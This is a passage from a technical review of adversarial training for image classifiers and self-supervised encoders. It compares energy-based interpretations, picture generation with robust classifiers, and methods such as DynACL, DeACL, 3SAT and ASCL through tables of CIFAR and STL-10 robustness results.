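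For a supervised robust classifier, the method of Santurkar and colleagues changes a picture by following the gradient of $f_\theta(\hat x,y) - s_\theta(\hat x)$ for a chosen class $y$. The $-s_\theta(\hat x)$ term moves the picture towards lower probability under the model. Wang and colleagues dropped this term in one variant, conditional sampling, and reversed its sign in another, reinforced conditional sampling. An encoder trained without labels has no classes to aim for, so Wang and colleagues' MaxEnt method starts from a batch of noise pictures and changes them so that their features spread out.

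| Encoder | Method | IS (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, ResNet-50 | Santurkar and colleagues' method | 9.26 | 56.72 |
| Supervised, ResNet-50 | Langevin | 9.65 | 63.34 |
| Supervised, ResNet-50 | conditional sampling | 9.77 | 56.26 |
| Supervised, ResNet-50 | reinforced conditional sampling | 9.80 | 55.91 |
| Label-free, ResNet-50 | PGD | 5.37 | 137.68 |
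| Label-free, ResNet-50 | MaxEnt | 9.61 | 40.25 |
| Label-free, ResNet-18 | MaxEnt | 8.68 | 36.44 |

It was new, and rather surprising, that an encoder trained with ACL and no labels could generate pictures at all, and do so about as well as a supervised one. DDPM, a diffusion model from 2020, had a similar Inception score (9.46) but a much better (lower) FID (3.17). Wang and colleagues saw realistic overall shapes in their pictures but common flaws in the local detail, which could explain their large FID. Their method takes at most 50 steps per picture, while the diffusion-type models of the time typically needed more than 1,000.

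The table gives limited support to the theory. Dropping the second term raised the Inception score by half a point, as predicted. Reversing its sign then added only 0.03, less than the score's standard variation, which Wang and colleagues put at around 0.1. Santurkar and colleagues had reported 7.5 for their method, and Wang and colleagues got 9.26 from it with the same pretrained network. So most of the improvement from 7.5 to 9.80 probably comes from better settings, such as step size and starting noise, and less from the new update rules.

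The label-free results are even harder to connect to the model. MaxEnt moves each picture to lower $\log \sum_j \exp(f_\theta(x_i,x_j))$, where the $x_j$ are the pictures in the batch. Wang and colleagues use this quantity to estimate $\log p_\theta(x_i)$, so MaxEnt moves pictures towards lower estimated probability under the model, while a sampler would move them towards higher probability. They motivate this as maximising the entropy, or diversity, of the batch. They also report setting the added noise to 0.0 for these runs, although Langevin sampling requires noise.

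*Demystifying Adversarial Training via A Unified Probabilistic Framework* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021), an earlier workshop version, had reported identical label-free scores for a method it called Langevin dynamics, with an update of the opposite sign. At least one of the two descriptions of how the pictures were made must be wrong. The highest label-free score, 9.61, also depended partly on labels, because the starting noise was fitted to each class separately. Without class information the score was almost as high, at 9.57.

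Zhu and colleagues had a simpler explanation for why robust classifiers can generate pictures. Generation works by moving downhill in energy. They found that an ordinary classifier's energy is sharp and fairly high around real pictures, so a downhill path tends to lead far from them. Adversarial training makes the energy there low and flat. To test this explanation, they trained classifiers on pictures with random noise and no attack. Classifiers trained with strong noise generated recognisable cars, birds and ships, while those trained with weak noise generated objects that were hard to make out. This fits the view that generation depends on flattening the energy and that an attack is an efficient way to flatten it. They also found that removing the term for the energy of the picture alone, the same change as in conditional sampling, improved the generated pictures.

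### The consistency penalty and robustness

Wang and colleagues also used the decomposition to design a training loss. They added to adversarial training the squared difference between the scores of the clean and attacked pairs:

$$\big(f_\theta(x,y) - f_\theta(\hat x,y)\big)^2 \quad \text{with labels}, \qquad \big(f_\theta(x,x^+) - f_\theta(\hat x,x^+)\big)^2 \quad \text{without.}$$

The first uses only the score of the true class, and the second uses the similarity to the other view. For the test without labels they trained an encoder with ACL, froze it and fitted a linear layer on clean pictures. All results are for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and 20 steps of PGD:

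| Training | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial training | ResNet-18 | 83.7% | 52.2% |
| TRADES | ResNet-18 | 82.5% | 54.3% |
| Supervised, with consistency penalty | ResNet-18 | 81.5% | 55.2% |
| Supervised adversarial training | WideResNet-34 | 86.8% | 53.6% |
| TRADES | WideResNet-34 | 83.4% | 57.0% |
| Supervised, with consistency penalty | WideResNet-34 | 86.6% | 57.0% |
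| ACL | ResNet-18, frozen | 66.6% | 21.4% |
| ACL, with consistency penalty | ResNet-18, frozen | 72.0% | 24.6% |

The penalty raised robust accuracy by about three points in each setting. On the larger supervised network, it matched TRADES in robust accuracy and had three points higher clean accuracy. This is the most useful practical result of the shared framework, because an idea formulated for labels also worked for views after one substitution.

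The gain without labels is less convincing than the gain with labels. ACL's baseline of 21.4% is weak, nine points below the lower of its two earlier results under the same protocol. The difference may come from the variant of ACL or the training settings that Wang and colleagues used, but a penalty that helps a weak encoder may help a strong one less. Clean accuracy also rose by 5.4 points, more than robust accuracy, so the penalty may have improved the features generally.

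Neither experiment includes AutoAttack. The only other attack on the label-free encoders was the weaker FGSM, and the penalty raised accuracy under it from 26.2% to 30.7%. RoCL's accuracy had fallen by eleven points when Fan and colleagues replaced PGD with AutoAttack, so a three-point gain under PGD could shrink or disappear. Adversarial logit pairing, a closely related method, matches all the class scores of the clean and attacked pictures, and Wang and colleagues note that earlier work had found it ineffective. Their penalty matches only one score, but its results need the same scrutiny.

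### Combining the two objectives

It makes sense to combine adversarial training and energy-based training if they change the same network in different ways, and Zhu and colleagues did so in Joint Energy Adversarial Training (JEAT). Its attack raises only $E_\theta(x,y)$, the energy of the labelled picture. This attack lowered an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 94.39% to 0.11%, while the usual attack lowered it to 0.12%. JEAT then updates the weights on the full likelihood, including the term for $p_\theta(x)$, which it estimates with Langevin samples. The pictures it generated had an Inception score of 8.80, compared with 7.50 for the original robust classifiers. *Adversarial Training Improves Joint Energy-Based Generative Modelling* (2022) also combined the two methods, and reported more stable training, better robustness and better pictures than JEM.

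*Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) compared the energies that different networks assign to clean, adversarial and generated pictures. Adversarial training narrowed the gap between clean and adversarial pictures, while joint energy models narrowed the gap between clean and generated ones. If adversarial training were a close approximation to maximum likelihood, it should have narrowed both gaps. The paper combines the two aims in a single min-max problem over energies.

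Another recent derivation, in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026), does not use the classifier as a model of pictures. It starts from two distributions, one concentrated on inputs close to the original and one on inputs that fool the classifier. Adversarial examples lie where the two overlap, so pushing the distributions apart makes them harder to find. From this the paper derives a lower bound on probabilistic robustness, which concerns how likely a random nearby change is to cause an error, and shows that maximising the bound gives adversarial training with an extra scaling factor.

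Researchers still use robust classifiers to help generate pictures. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) trains a classifier with PGD and uses its gradients to guide a generative model towards a chosen class. The paper cites Srinivas and Fleuret's finding that one can alter an ordinary classifier's gradients arbitrarily without changing its loss or accuracy. It argues that adversarial training prevents this because the attack depends on the gradients. This argument holds for the gradient of the loss but not for the gradient of a single class score, which the function $c(x)$ can still change without affecting the adversarial loss.

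## Why training without labels gave less robustness, 2022–2023

The energy-based derivation gave supervised and self-supervised adversarial training the same form, but training without labels still produced much less robustness. Luo and colleagues measured the gap in 2023 and traced most of it to data augmentation, which contrastive learning needs but which makes robust training harder. Other groups attributed the gap to the difficulty of learning features and robustness at once, or to pairs of images that pull the encoder in opposite directions.

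### The gap on one network

Luo and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 for each. They froze the encoder and trained a linear layer on clean images. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 46.23% for supervised adversarial training, 37.62% for ACL and 26.12% for RoCL.

AdvCL scored 42.57%, higher than ACL, but it took its pseudo-labels from an encoder trained on ImageNet. When Luo and colleagues replaced this encoder with one trained only on CIFAR-10, AdvCL fell to 37.46%. Fan and colleagues had made a similar swap and found almost no drop when they tested with PGD. It is unclear why the two results differ.

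When training doesn't include attacks, learning with and without labels differ by less than one point in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Good features on this dataset therefore don't require labels, so Luo and colleagues looked for something in contrastive training that does little harm until attacks are added.

### What strong augmentation does to the training pictures

Supervised adversarial training on CIFAR-10 uses mild augmentation, which shifts the picture slightly and sometimes flips it. ACL and RoCL used SimCLR's much stronger augmentation. It may crop a picture to as little as a tenth of the original and enlarge the crop to full size. It also changes the colours in 80% of the views and removes them in 20%.

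Contrastive learning needs strong augmentation because, without labels, it has no other way to group pictures of different dogs together. Crops of two different dogs can look alike, and an encoder that matches each crop to the other views of its own picture tends to place both dogs close to each other. Mild augmentation produces too few such overlaps, and the features get worse.

Luo and colleagues measured two side effects. The first is a shift between training and test data. They compared augmented training pictures with unaltered test pictures using the maximum mean discrepancy, which uses the average similarity of pairs within and between two collections to measure how far apart the collections are. The distance was about six times larger with the contrastive augmentations than with the supervised ones, so an encoder may become robust around pictures that look little like the test pictures.

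Second, classes can become impossible to separate. If two pictures from different classes differ by less than 16/255 at every value, some third picture lies within 8/255 of both. An attacker can change either one into that third picture, so no classifier can be right about both. Earlier work had found that CIFAR-10 pictures from different classes stay further apart than this under supervised augmentation. But when Luo and colleagues made 50 random versions of each training picture with the contrastive augmentations, the smallest distance between classes was close to zero. Some pictures have large areas of plain white or black, so crops that miss the object can be identical even when the pictures belong to different classes.

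The distance test is weaker evidence than it looks because it depends only on the closest pair among 2.5 million augmented pictures. A few blank crops would bring that pair's distance to zero, even though they might have little effect on training.

Luo and colleagues also offer a theorem. Let $\rho$ be a limit on the distance between the augmented and the test distributions, measured by the cost $c$ of moving one onto the other. Then, with high probability,

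$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}[\ell(x)] \;\le\; \gamma\rho + \mathbb{E}_{\text{aug}}[\phi_\gamma(x)] + \epsilon_n, \qquad \phi_\gamma(x_0) = \sup_x \{\ell(x) - \gamma\, c(x,x_0)\} .$$

Here $\phi_\gamma$ is the worst loss near a training picture, with a penalty $\gamma$ for moving away from it, and $\epsilon_n$ shrinks as the number of training pictures grows. They conclude that a very large $\rho$ guarantees poor test performance. That does not follow, because the theorem gives an upper bound on the test loss, so a larger $\rho$ allows a higher loss but does not force one.

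Their experiments on augmentation strength are more convincing. They defined a strength $s$ between 0 and 1, where $s=1$ is the full contrastive augmentation and $s=0$ leaves only the horizontal flip. At $s=0.5$, a crop keeps at least 55% of the picture. As they lowered $s$, clean accuracy fell while robust accuracy at first rose. The best compromise was around 0.5, where ACL reached 41.79%, closing about half of the gap to supervised training.

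Strong augmentation also made supervised adversarial training worse in their tests, so the harm is not specific to the contrastive loss. A supervised method can do without strong augmentation because labels show which pictures belong together.

The energy-based account in the previous section is consistent with this result but does not predict it. That account treats the views as the data, so maximising their likelihood fits a model to distorted images. The derivation does not show whether the resulting robustness will carry over to undistorted images.

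### Weakening the augmentation during training

Since no fixed strength was good enough, Luo and colleagues changed it during training. Their method, DynACL (Dynamic Adversarial Contrastive Learning), starts with strong augmentation to learn useful features and ends with weak augmentation to make them robust on realistic pictures. In pass $t$ of $T$ through the data, the strength is

$$s(t) = 1 - \Big\lfloor \frac{t}{K} \Big\rfloor \cdot \frac{K}{T} .$$

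With $T = 1000$ and $K = 50$, the strength drops by 0.05 every 50 passes and is 0.05 during the last 50.

The weights of the two losses change at the same time. DynACL keeps ACL's Dual Stream design, with one contrastive loss on clean views and another on attacked views, and minimises

$$(1-w)\,\ell_{\mathrm{NCE}}^{\text{clean}} + (1+w)\,\ell_{\mathrm{NCE}}^{\text{attacked}}, \qquad w(t) = \tfrac23\big(1 - s(t)\big) .$$

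The two losses start with equal weight. Halfway through, the weights are 0.67 and 1.33, and at the end they are 0.37 and 1.63.

DynACL reached 45.04% robust accuracy, compared with 37.62% for ACL. Luo and colleagues also borrowed two techniques from BYOL, using a slowly changing target network and blocking gradients through it. These explain almost none of the gain in robustness, since the changing schedule without them gave 44.92%. The target network did raise clean accuracy by more than two points.

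The strength can stop falling early with little loss of robustness. Luo and colleagues stopped the decline at 0.3 in a variant with the pseudo-label stage described below, and robust accuracy was 45.89%, compared with 46.46% for the full decline. Most of the benefit seems to come from putting a strong phase before a mild one, and the exact end point matters much less. The decay period $K$ also matters little, since values from 1 to 100 all gave robust accuracy between 45.77% and 46.46%.

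### A short stage with pseudo-labels

DynACL++ adds a short second stage to reduce the mismatch between separating pictures and separating classes. It runs as follows:

1. The clean branch of the encoder computes features for every training picture, and k-means sorts the pictures into clusters. Each cluster number becomes a pseudo-label.
2. A linear classifier learns the pseudo-labels from clean pictures for 10 passes, on top of the frozen adversarial branch.
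3. The whole network trains for 25 passes with the TRADES loss on the same pseudo-labels.

AdvCL had also used clusters, but throughout pre-training, which takes much longer than the short stage. On one graphics card, DynACL++ took 30.3 hours in total, ACL 32.7 and AdvCL 105.0.

Luo and colleagues tested the two parts separately on CIFAR-10:

| Changing schedule | Pseudo-label stage | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Gain | Clean accuracy |
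|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 37.62% | – | 79.32% |
| no | yes | 43.24% | +5.62 | 77.40% |
| yes | no | 45.04% | +7.42 | 77.41% |
| yes | yes | 46.46% | +8.84 | 79.81% |

The separate gains add up to 13.04 points, but together the two parts gained only 8.84, so they partly fix the same weakness. The row labelled as a schedule change also includes the change in loss weights. Keeping the weights equal lowered the full method's result from 46.46% to 44.81%.

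Augmentation is only part of what holds ACL back. Pre-training in the second row used strong augmentation throughout, yet 25 passes of adversarial training on clusters closed about two-thirds of the gap to supervised training. Training on class-like groups also helps, even when no person has labeled them.

### Whether it beat supervised training

Luo and colleagues claimed that DynACL++ was the first self-supervised method to surpass its supervised counterpart. Their results on three datasets, all with a frozen encoder and AutoAttack, support this only in part:

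| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial training | 46.23% | 23.27% | 29.21% |
| RoCL | 26.12% | 8.72% | 26.51% |
| ACL | 37.62% | 15.68% | 33.24% |
| AdvCL, without ImageNet | 37.46% | 15.45% | 45.26% |
| DynACL | 45.04% | 19.25% | 46.59% |
| DynACL++ | 46.46% | 20.05% | 47.21% |

On CIFAR-10 the lead is 0.23 points, which is within the variation between training runs. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports 46.95% for plain supervised PGD training on a closely related network, averaged over three runs with a standard deviation of 0.54. The two methods therefore seem about equally robust, but the supervised network of Luo and colleagues was more accurate on clean images, at 84.35% compared with 79.81%.

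The supervised baseline was also simple. Luo and colleagues used well-tuned settings, but they trained it with the original loss from Mądry and colleagues and without extra images. The second stage of Luo and colleagues' own method uses TRADES, which usually gives more robustness than that loss.

On CIFAR-100, DynACL++ was 3.2 points less robust than supervised adversarial training, and its pseudo-label stage added only 0.8 points. Clusters may match a hundred similar classes less well than ten distinct ones.

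The 18-point lead on STL-10 is more simply explained by the amount of training data. STL-10 has 5,000 labelled training pictures and 100,000 unlabelled ones, and a purely supervised method can use only the labelled ones. Supervised training reached a clean accuracy of 49.38%, compared with 70.93% for DynACL++. Even ACL beat it. The result shows the value of unlabelled pictures, which the semi-supervised work of 2019 had already established. Robust self-training would have been a better comparison because it can use both labelled and unlabelled pictures.

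Label-free pre-training looked better when Luo and colleagues then retrained the whole network adversarially with the true labels. Retraining from DynACL's weights gave 50.54%, compared with 48.96% from the supervised network's. ACL had already reached 49.46% under this protocol.

### Training for longer

Long training affects the two kinds of adversarial training differently. In supervised training, robust accuracy on test pictures peaks and then falls while accuracy on attacked training pictures keeps rising, which is called robust overfitting. In the runs of Luo and colleagues, it began after about 100 passes and eventually lowered robust test accuracy by 12 points. The robust accuracy of DynACL, which trains without labels, was still rising after 2,000 passes. ACL's also rose throughout training without DynACL's changing schedule, so the schedule cannot be the reason.

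Luo and colleagues found this surprising and did not test a cause. One plausible explanation is that a network can memorise a fixed label for each picture, whereas the targets in contrastive training change with every batch and crop. A result for AdvCL, the contrastive method that trains on fixed pseudo-labels from the start, fits this explanation. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Asymmetric InfoNCE* (Yu, Lou and colleagues, 2022) found that AdvCL overfitted severely in 1,000 passes and did better with 400.

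### Learning features first and robustness second

A year before DynACL, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022; not the group that designed TRADES) argued in *Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness* that the trouble came from doing two hard things at once. Their method, DeACL, split the work into two stages.

The first stage is ordinary SimCLR without any attack. The resulting encoder $f_1$ is not robust, but it gives every picture a useful feature vector $z_1 = f_1(x)$. In the second stage, a new encoder $f_2$ learns to reproduce these vectors and to keep its output stable under attack. If $d$ is a distance based on cosine similarity, the loss is

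$$d\big(f_2(x),\, z_1\big) + 2\, d\big(f_2(x'),\, f_2(x)\big),$$

where five steps of PGD choose the attacked picture $x'$ to move its features away from $z_1$. The form is that of TRADES. The first term replaces the classification loss, with a feature vector where the label was, and the second is a stability term. Zhang and colleagues compare this to the use of pseudo-labels in semi-supervised training.

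With a frozen encoder, DeACL's robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 45.31% on CIFAR-10 and 20.34% on CIFAR-100, about the same as DynACL's. Replacing SimCLR with MoCo v2, another contrastive method, in the first stage raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 46.29%. This matched the plain supervised baseline a year before DynACL++ did.

DeACL was also much faster to train. Zhang and colleagues reason that learning without labels takes perhaps ten times as many passes as learning with them, and that attacks make each pass perhaps seven times slower. Doing both together multiplies the training time by 70, while doing them one after the other multiplies it by about 17. They measured 0.45 days of pre-training on one graphics card for DeACL, compared with 2.65 for ACL. *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* (2024) still chose DeACL as the state-of-the-art way to make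 an encoder robust, partly because it needs little compute.

Separate stages allow separate settings, and Zhang and colleagues used this to find out which settings matter. They changed one at a time in the second stage:

| Change in the second stage | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|
| None | 45.31% |
| Random starting weights | 44.63% |
| Projection head added | 42.48% |
| Weight decay of $10^{-6}$ instead of $5 \times 10^{-4}$ | 34.77% |
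| Contrastive term added | 34.18% |
| Strong augmentation of the clean pictures only | 34.47% |
| Strong augmentation of the attacked pictures only | 7.62% |
| Strong augmentation of both | 6.93% |

The last rows strongly support what Luo and colleagues later said about augmentation. When only the attacked pictures were strongly augmented, clean accuracy hardly changed, at 79.93%, but robustness almost disappeared. But this drop is much larger than any seen in ACL, so it must be partly due to how DeACL's second stage works.

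A more mundane possible explanation for the gap is weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every update. Supervised adversarial training works best with a weight decay of $5 \times 10^{-4}$. RoCL and ACL used $10^{-6}$, a value suited to ordinary contrastive learning, and in DeACL that choice alone lowered the score by more than ten points. None of these studies retrained ACL with the larger value, so it is unknown how much of ACL's deficit came from using the smaller one.

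Fang, He and colleagues (2025), in *3SAT*, kept everything in a single run but made the adversarial part easier. ACL asks the encoder to match two views that are both strongly augmented and both attacked. 3SAT trains on augmented views with BYOL's loss and attacks only the original picture $x$:

$$\ell(v, v') + s(t)\,\ell(x,\, x+\delta), \qquad s(t) = \max\Big(0,\, \frac{t-W}{T-W}\Big) .$$

The loss $\ell$ is the squared distance between normalised features. The weight $s(t)$ is zero for the first $W$ passes and then rises steadily to one. (It is unrelated to DynACL's $s$, which measures augmentation.) Without this gradual start, training collapsed. A picture and its attacked copy look almost identical, so early in training the encoder can make the second term small by ignoring most of its input.

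3SAT needs one attack per picture, while ACL and DynACL need two. It took 14.28 hours, compared with 29.4 for DynACL. Fang and colleagues report that 3SAT with a frozen encoder had robust accuracy of 49.73% on CIFAR-10, 28.04% on CIFAR-100 and 48.20% on STL-10. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 89.14%, almost ten points above DynACL++'s.

DynACL, DeACL and 3SAT all learn features from strongly augmented clean images, shift the emphasis to robustness later, and do the robust training on images close to the originals. AdvCL had already done robust training on such images in 2021.

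Weakening the augmentation also makes the adversarial task easier, and none of these experiments changes one without the other. It is therefore hard to tell whether the lower robustness comes from the augmentation or from the difficulty of training.

### Pairs that pull in opposite directions

Yu and colleagues looked for the cause in the contrastive loss. Suppose an attack changes a picture of a dog until its features nearly match those of a ship picture in the same batch. The loss pulls the clean dog picture towards its attacked copy, because they are a positive pair, and pushes it away from the ship picture, which is a negative. Because the copy and the ship picture have nearly the same features, the pull and the push largely cancel. Yu and colleagues call this identity confusion.

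Their first remedy makes the pull one-sided. The attacked copy should move back towards the clean picture, while the clean picture should move less towards the copy. They split the similarity between a clean feature vector $z$ and an attacked one $z'$ into two parts:

$$\mathrm{sim}^\alpha(z, z') = \alpha\,\overline{\mathrm{sim}}(z, z') + (1-\alpha)\,\overline{\mathrm{sim}}(z', z),$$

where $\overline{\mathrm{sim}}(a,b)$ has the usual value but lets training move only $a$. At $\alpha = 0.5$ this is the ordinary loss. At $\alpha = 1$ only the clean features move, and in their experiment all pictures then collapsed to one point. Values below 0.5 worked better than the ordinary loss, although performance began to drop below 0.2. The full method raises $\alpha$ towards 0.5 as clean and attacked features come closer together.

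The second remedy gives more weight to negatives that resemble the picture, so the loss pushes the attacked dog away from the ship more strongly. Some of those negatives will be other dogs, so a correction term reduces the push on them.

With a frozen encoder and a linear layer trained on clean images, the two remedies together raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 38.98% to 42.96% for RoCL and from 51.00% to 52.65% for AdvCL. These results are for 20-step PGD, under which RoCL had appeared much more robust than under AutoAttack, so they cannot be compared with the figures for DynACL.

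The evidence that identity confusion limits robustness is modest. In a simplified model, a fixed $\alpha$ raised clean accuracy from 78.90% to 81.29% but left robust accuracy almost unchanged (50.27% and 50.24%). Letting $\alpha$ change during training raised robust accuracy by about one point. The conflict probably exists, and it has no direct counterpart in supervised training, where the label stays fixed when an attack alters the image. But removing it improved robustness less than changing the augmentation did.

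### Where the gap stands

The answer in 2025 and 2026 depends on what one compares. These are robust accuracies under AutoAttack at 8/255:

| Training | Network | Generated pictures | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, plain PGD | PreActResNet-18 | no | 46.95% | 23.78% |
| 3SAT, frozen encoder | ResNet-18 | no | 49.73% | 28.04% |
| Supervised, Sehwag and colleagues (2021) | ResNet-18 | yes | 55.54% | – |
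| Supervised, ViT-L/2 | large vision transformer | yes | 74.97% | 44.07% |

On small networks trained without extra images, the gap that Luo and colleagues measured has closed, and 3SAT is ahead of supervised training if its results hold up. *An Empirical Study of Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff and Training Efficiency in Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) also claims to beat a robust supervised baseline, using a method that cuts each image into many crops and trains in 97 minutes.

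Fang and colleagues make a larger claim, that 3SAT beats the best supervised ResNet-18 by 11.25 points. They measured its score of 66.79% after adversarially fine-tuning the whole network with all the labels, so it reflects both kinds of training. The score is also surprisingly high. Every earlier encoder in their comparison scored between 45% and 51% under this protocol, and WideResNet-28-10, a much larger supervised network, needed millions of generated images to reach 67.31%. Fang and colleagues also list 8.72% for RoCL with an adversarially trained linear layer, apparently because someone copied its CIFAR-100 score into the wrong column. Luo and colleagues had reported 29.69%. The 66.79% needs an independent test before it can support strong conclusions.

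Without limits on size and data, supervised training is far ahead. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained the transformer in the last row with the TRADES loss for 10,000 passes on a mixture of real and diffusion-generated pictures. Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026), whose list ends in 2024, gives a slightly higher figure, 75.28%, for the most robust CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, a very large WideResNet. That network's clean accuracy was 93.6%, 5.9 points below the best ordinary classifier.

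The lead of about 25 points over 3SAT is weak evidence about the effect of labels, because so much else differs. Wu and colleagues trained a smaller transformer with and without generated images. Its accuracy under 40-step PGD was 56.85% with real images alone and 73.77% when nine-tenths of the images were generated. DynACL, DeACL and 3SAT all used a ResNet-18, and their CIFAR-10 results did not use generated images. It is not known how much of the lead would remain if a label-free method had the same network, data and computing time.

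## Whether the two kinds of training learn the same representations, 2021–2025

Supervised adversarial training uses labels and compares each image with class vectors, while self-supervised adversarial training uses no labels and compares images with each other. Either difference could explain the gap in robust accuracy that Luo and colleagues measured. Supervised contrastive learning helps separate the two explanations because it uses labels but still compares images with each other. The results suggest that labels matter more than the form of the loss. Researchers have also found that adversarial training makes the networks' inner layers more alike, but this doesn't show that the two methods work in the same way.

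### Contrastive learning with labels

Khosla and colleagues introduced supervised contrastive learning (SupCon) in 2020. It keeps the softmax over similarities but counts every picture of the same class as a positive. If $P$ is the set of positives for a view $x$, and $A$ contains every other view in the batch, the loss is

$$\ell_{\mathrm{SupCon}}(x) = -\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} \log \frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(g(x), g(p))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{a \in A} \exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(g(x), g(a))/\tau\big)} .$$

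When $P$ contains only the other view of the same picture, this is InfoNCE, so labels change only which views count as positives. In a CIFAR-10 batch of 128 pictures with two views each, about 25 of the 254 views of other pictures show the same class as $x$. SupCon pulls $x$ towards these views, whereas SimCLR pushes $x$ away from them as false negatives.

Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility*, compared three losses without any adversarial training. They trained a ResNet-50 with each for 1,000 passes, used nearly the same augmentation and averaged five runs. Normally trained networks score 0% under AutoAttack at 8/255, so they used a budget of 1/255:

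| Loss | Labels | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | yes | 95.4% | 18.6% | 74.9% | 13.6% |
| SupCon | yes | 95.5% | 24.3% | 76.3% | 11.9% |
| SimCLR | no | 92.7% | 13.7% | 68.9% | 8.7% |

Adding labels to the contrastive loss raised robust accuracy by 10.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 points on CIFAR-100. Replacing cross-entropy with SupCon, a contrastive loss that also uses labels, raised it by 5.7 points on CIFAR-10 but lowered it by 1.7 points on CIFAR-100, so changing the form of the loss had no consistent effect.

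Gupta and colleagues blame the false negatives. Because SimCLR pushes all pictures apart, it spreads their features evenly over a sphere, and many pictures end up close to a boundary between classes. The average distance between pictures of different classes was 1.98 times the distance within a class for SupCon and 1.19 for SimCLR.

To test this explanation, they removed from the negatives any picture whose features were very similar to those of $x$. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 13.7% to 19.3%, closing about half of the gap to SupCon without using labels. The same change helped adversarial training less. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, RoCL rose from 40.8% to 43.1% and ACL from 39.8% to 41.3%. (It is unclear why this RoCL baseline is so far above the 26% to 28% that other groups measured.)

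### Published encoders on ImageNet

Gupta and colleagues also tested encoders that other groups had trained on ImageNet. Under AutoAttack at 0.25/255, robust accuracy was 16.16% for a supervised ResNet-50, 4.41% for SimCLR and 17.34% for BYOL. BYOL trains without negatives, so its result fits their explanation. DINO also trains without negatives, but its results were less clear. On a vision transformer, it did better than the supervised version under the same attack (51.46% vs. 46.99%) but much worse under PGD at 1/255 (14.14% vs. 27.53%).

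Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, reached the opposite conclusion, that self-supervised encoders are generally more robust than supervised ones. They tested seven self-supervised ResNet-50s and one supervised one, all without adversarial training. Besides ImageNet, they covered transfer to other picture collections, segmentation (assigning a class to every pixel) and detection (finding people in photographs). These are the shares of clean performance that each model lost under attack, with the encoder frozen:

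| Encoder | ImageNet | Transfer | Segmentation | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 55% | 60% | 78% | 79% |
| MoCoV3 | 46% | 51% | 74% | 79% |
| BYOL | 48% | 55% | 75% | 80% |
| VICReg | 48% | 54% | 74% | 84% |
| Barlow Twins | 49% | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| SimCLR | 53% | 57% | 74% | 85% |
| DINO | 55% | 57% | 76% | 75% |
| SwAV | 57% | 60% | 75% | 76% |

Five of the seven self-supervised encoders lost less performance under attack than the supervised one on ImageNet. This advantage was small in segmentation, where every model lost about three-quarters of its performance, and disappeared for several encoders in detection. Çağatan and colleagues suggest that attacks on segmentation mainly exploit the layers added for that task. The advantage also narrowed in transfer to other datasets when they fine-tuned the whole network. With a frozen encoder, the ImageNet ranking largely carried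 over to other datasets under attacks fitted to each image (rank correlation 0.79), but after fine-tuning the correlation was only 0.12.

The classification results of Çağatan and colleagues are averages over many attacks, while AutoAttack measures the worst case, so these averages do not overturn the results of Gupta and colleagues. They include universal attacks, which add the same change to every picture. An encoder that resists universal attacks does well in such an average even if an attack fitted to each picture would defeat it.

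Published encoders also differ in much more than their use of labels. Çağatan and colleagues compared three versions of MoCo, all trained contrastively without labels, and found losses of 71%, 52% and 46% on ImageNet. They attribute most of the improvement to extra layers that follow the encoder during training. The 25-point range among these versions is larger than the nine-point gap between the supervised encoder and the best self-supervised one, so the controlled CIFAR experiments are better evidence about the effect of labels.

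Çağatan and colleagues also tried to determine whether the encoder or the final classifier causes the errors, but they used only FGSM for this and warn that stronger attacks might give a different answer. Results from FGSM alone deserve little weight. For example, the SupCon network of Gupta and colleagues kept 38.8% accuracy under FGSM at 8/255, although stronger attacks at that budget reduce normally trained networks to zero.

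### Adding attacks to supervised contrastive learning

Bui, Le and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Achieving Efficient Robustness with Adversarial Supervised Contrastive Learning*, built an adversarial version of SupCon called ASCL. A PGD-attacked copy of each picture takes the place of the second augmented view. The loss pulls a picture towards its own attacked copy and towards clean and attacked pictures of the same class. They add it to supervised adversarial training:

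$$\ell = \ell_{\mathrm{AT}} + \lambda_1\, \ell_{\mathrm{SupCon}} + \lambda_2\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\,|\,x)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\,|\,x')\big).$$

Here $\ell_{\mathrm{AT}}$ is the cross-entropy on clean and attacked pictures, and the last term is the stability term familiar from TRADES.

Attacks can move two pictures of dogs in different directions, one towards "cat" and the other towards "shark", so pulling their representations together may not help. The best version of ASCL therefore compares $x$ only with pictures that the network currently assigns to the same class as $x$. By the end of training, it used about 11 positives and 14 negatives per picture, compared with 26 and 229 without this selection.

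On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-20, ASCL reached 42.0% under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 36.1% for supervised adversarial training and 36.3% for TRADES. Testing the terms separately shows that most of the gain came from the stability term:

| Added to supervised adversarial training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.8% | 36.1% |
| SupCon | 80.1% | 34.7% |
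| Stability term | 75.4% | 40.0% |
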